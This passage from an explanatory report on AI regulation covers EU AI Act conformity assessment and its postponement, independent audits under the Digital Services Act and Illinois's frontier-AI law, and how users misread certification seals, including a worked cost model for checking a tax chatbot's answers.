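Under the Act's original text (European Union, 2024), providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems follow a procedure that involves no notified body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its own quality management system complies with the Act, then examines its own technical documents to decide whether the product complies. A company like SCHUFA could therefore assess its own credit score and put the CE mark on it.

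Biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, can face stricter treatment. Their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply standards that the EU has recognised, and otherwise need a notified body. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those laws require. (The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online guide to this part of the Act, warns that amendments in 2026 have changed the provision.)

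A provider that needs a notified body can usually choose which one, as PIP could. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents, and continues to monitor the quality system. The Act also lets the body run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. The certificate's value to a user depends largely on how often the body runs these tests, since PIP also had good documents.

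A careful buyer can tell the two kinds of assessment apart because a notified body's identification number appears next to the CE mark if it took part. But few people know this, and someone like OQ, whose bank bought the score, would probably never see the mark.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment arrangements. An expert told Euronews (2025) that countries could not approve assessment bodies until those national structures existed.

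Systems already on sale may avoid assessment for longer. Cuatrecasas explains that if a company lawfully sold a type of high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore don't have to reassess products people already use, but they have a reason to delay improvements. In 2028, a credit-scoring system without a CE mark could be either unlawful or exempt because its type was already on sale before the relevant date.

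### Audits of large platforms and frontier developers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms. The first reports came out in late 2024.

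Raji and colleagues criticised the draft of this law for calling auditors "independent" even though the platform chose and paid them. The final version kept that arrangement but added protections. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform may remove confidential passages from the published report, but the European Commission receives the whole document.

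Illinois has adopted a similar approach for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. From 1 January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require an annual independent audit of every developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a possible new phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies have so far only disclosed.

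The developer will choose and pay the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have relevant expertise and can see unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Didech, a legislator who supported the bill, expects small specialist firms and the large accounting firms to do the work. The section on audits doesn't explicitly prevent an auditor from also selling the developer advice, the arrangement that compromised Arthur Andersen.

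Illinois's law is weaker than the EU's in one important way. The developer publishes the auditor's report with redactions, and the copy it sends the state is redacted too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law doesn't explicitly give any state body the right to see the full report. So officials may find it hard to judge whether a redacted passage contained a real secret or was just embarrassing.

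Federal and state politicians are considering other models. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Developers would still hire their auditors, but an auditor could presumably lose its licence for bad work. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar scheme would be practical. Gujarat went further than either proposal by taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

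### Auditing procedures and testing decisions

In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the part of the Act about its safety framework, which the developer writes itself. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority. The law does not require the auditor to test the model.

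A developer could pass an audit by following a poor framework. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to test each new model on 50 dangerous requests before release. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran all 50 tests every time. But by the rule of three, no failures in 50 tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The auditor can recommend ways to improve compliance, but the law gives the developer a lot of freedom to decide what its framework requires.

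Still, audits of procedures can reveal things that tests of a model can't. If an auditor finds that the provider tests every update properly and withdraws the ones that do badly, the man has some reason to rely on versions that no accountant has checked. The audit can also show whether staff reported bad results or hid them. Ideally he would have both a recent test of the chatbot's tax answers and an audit showing that the provider retests it after each change.

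A favourable Illinois audit doesn't show that a chatbot gives correct tax advice. The audit covers catastrophic risks, and wrong tax advice isn't one, so a chatbot could pass a rigorous audit and still get every question about home offices wrong.

### What people read into a seal

Journalists have made the Illinois audits sound like more than they are. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reported that the law requires the largest companies to prove their most powerful systems are safe before release. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, describes audits of the models themselves. Users who see only the words "independently audited" know less about the law than these journalists, so they will probably also read too much into the audits, as many Americans do with FDA approval.

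Companies can also encourage the misunderstanding. Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the internet to build a face recognition system, claimed that the system was 100% accurate for every demographic group when tested with a method used by a civil liberties organisation. Raji and colleagues note that this claim did not address the main legal and ethical complaint about the company, which was how it had obtained the photographs.

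People can keep trusting a familiar symbol after its meaning has changed. On Twitter, a blue tick used to show that the company had checked the identity of a well-known person or organisation. After the site became X, anyone could buy one. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because the tick misled people about which accounts were genuine.

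People can reasonably check a chatbot's answers less when it has a seal, provided the assessor is strict. Suppose a sound chatbot gets 2% of tax questions wrong, an unsound one gets 20% wrong, and the user again starts out 70% confident that the chatbot is sound. As in the earlier cost model, a mistake costs $1,000, and a layperson who checks catches half of all errors but wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers.

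| What the man knows | Chance that his answer is wrong | Average gain from checking, before the cost of his time |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 7.4% | $28 |
| Pass from the strict assessor | 3.5% | $8 |
| Pass from the lenient assessor | 6.8% | $25 |

If he values the half-hour it takes to check at $15, he should check when the chatbot has no certificate or only a pass from the lenient assessor, and skip the check when the strict assessor has passed it. But the two seals may look identical, and if he mistakes the lenient one for the strict one, he will skip a check that was worth making and be worse off than if there had been no seal.

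The certificate would be more useful if the provider showed the limits of the test next to the answer, for example "Accountants tested this chatbot on homeowners with one business." The man who rents his home and runs two businesses from it would then have a good reason to look up the rule. He can't tell from a badge that reads "independently certified" which questions are risky.
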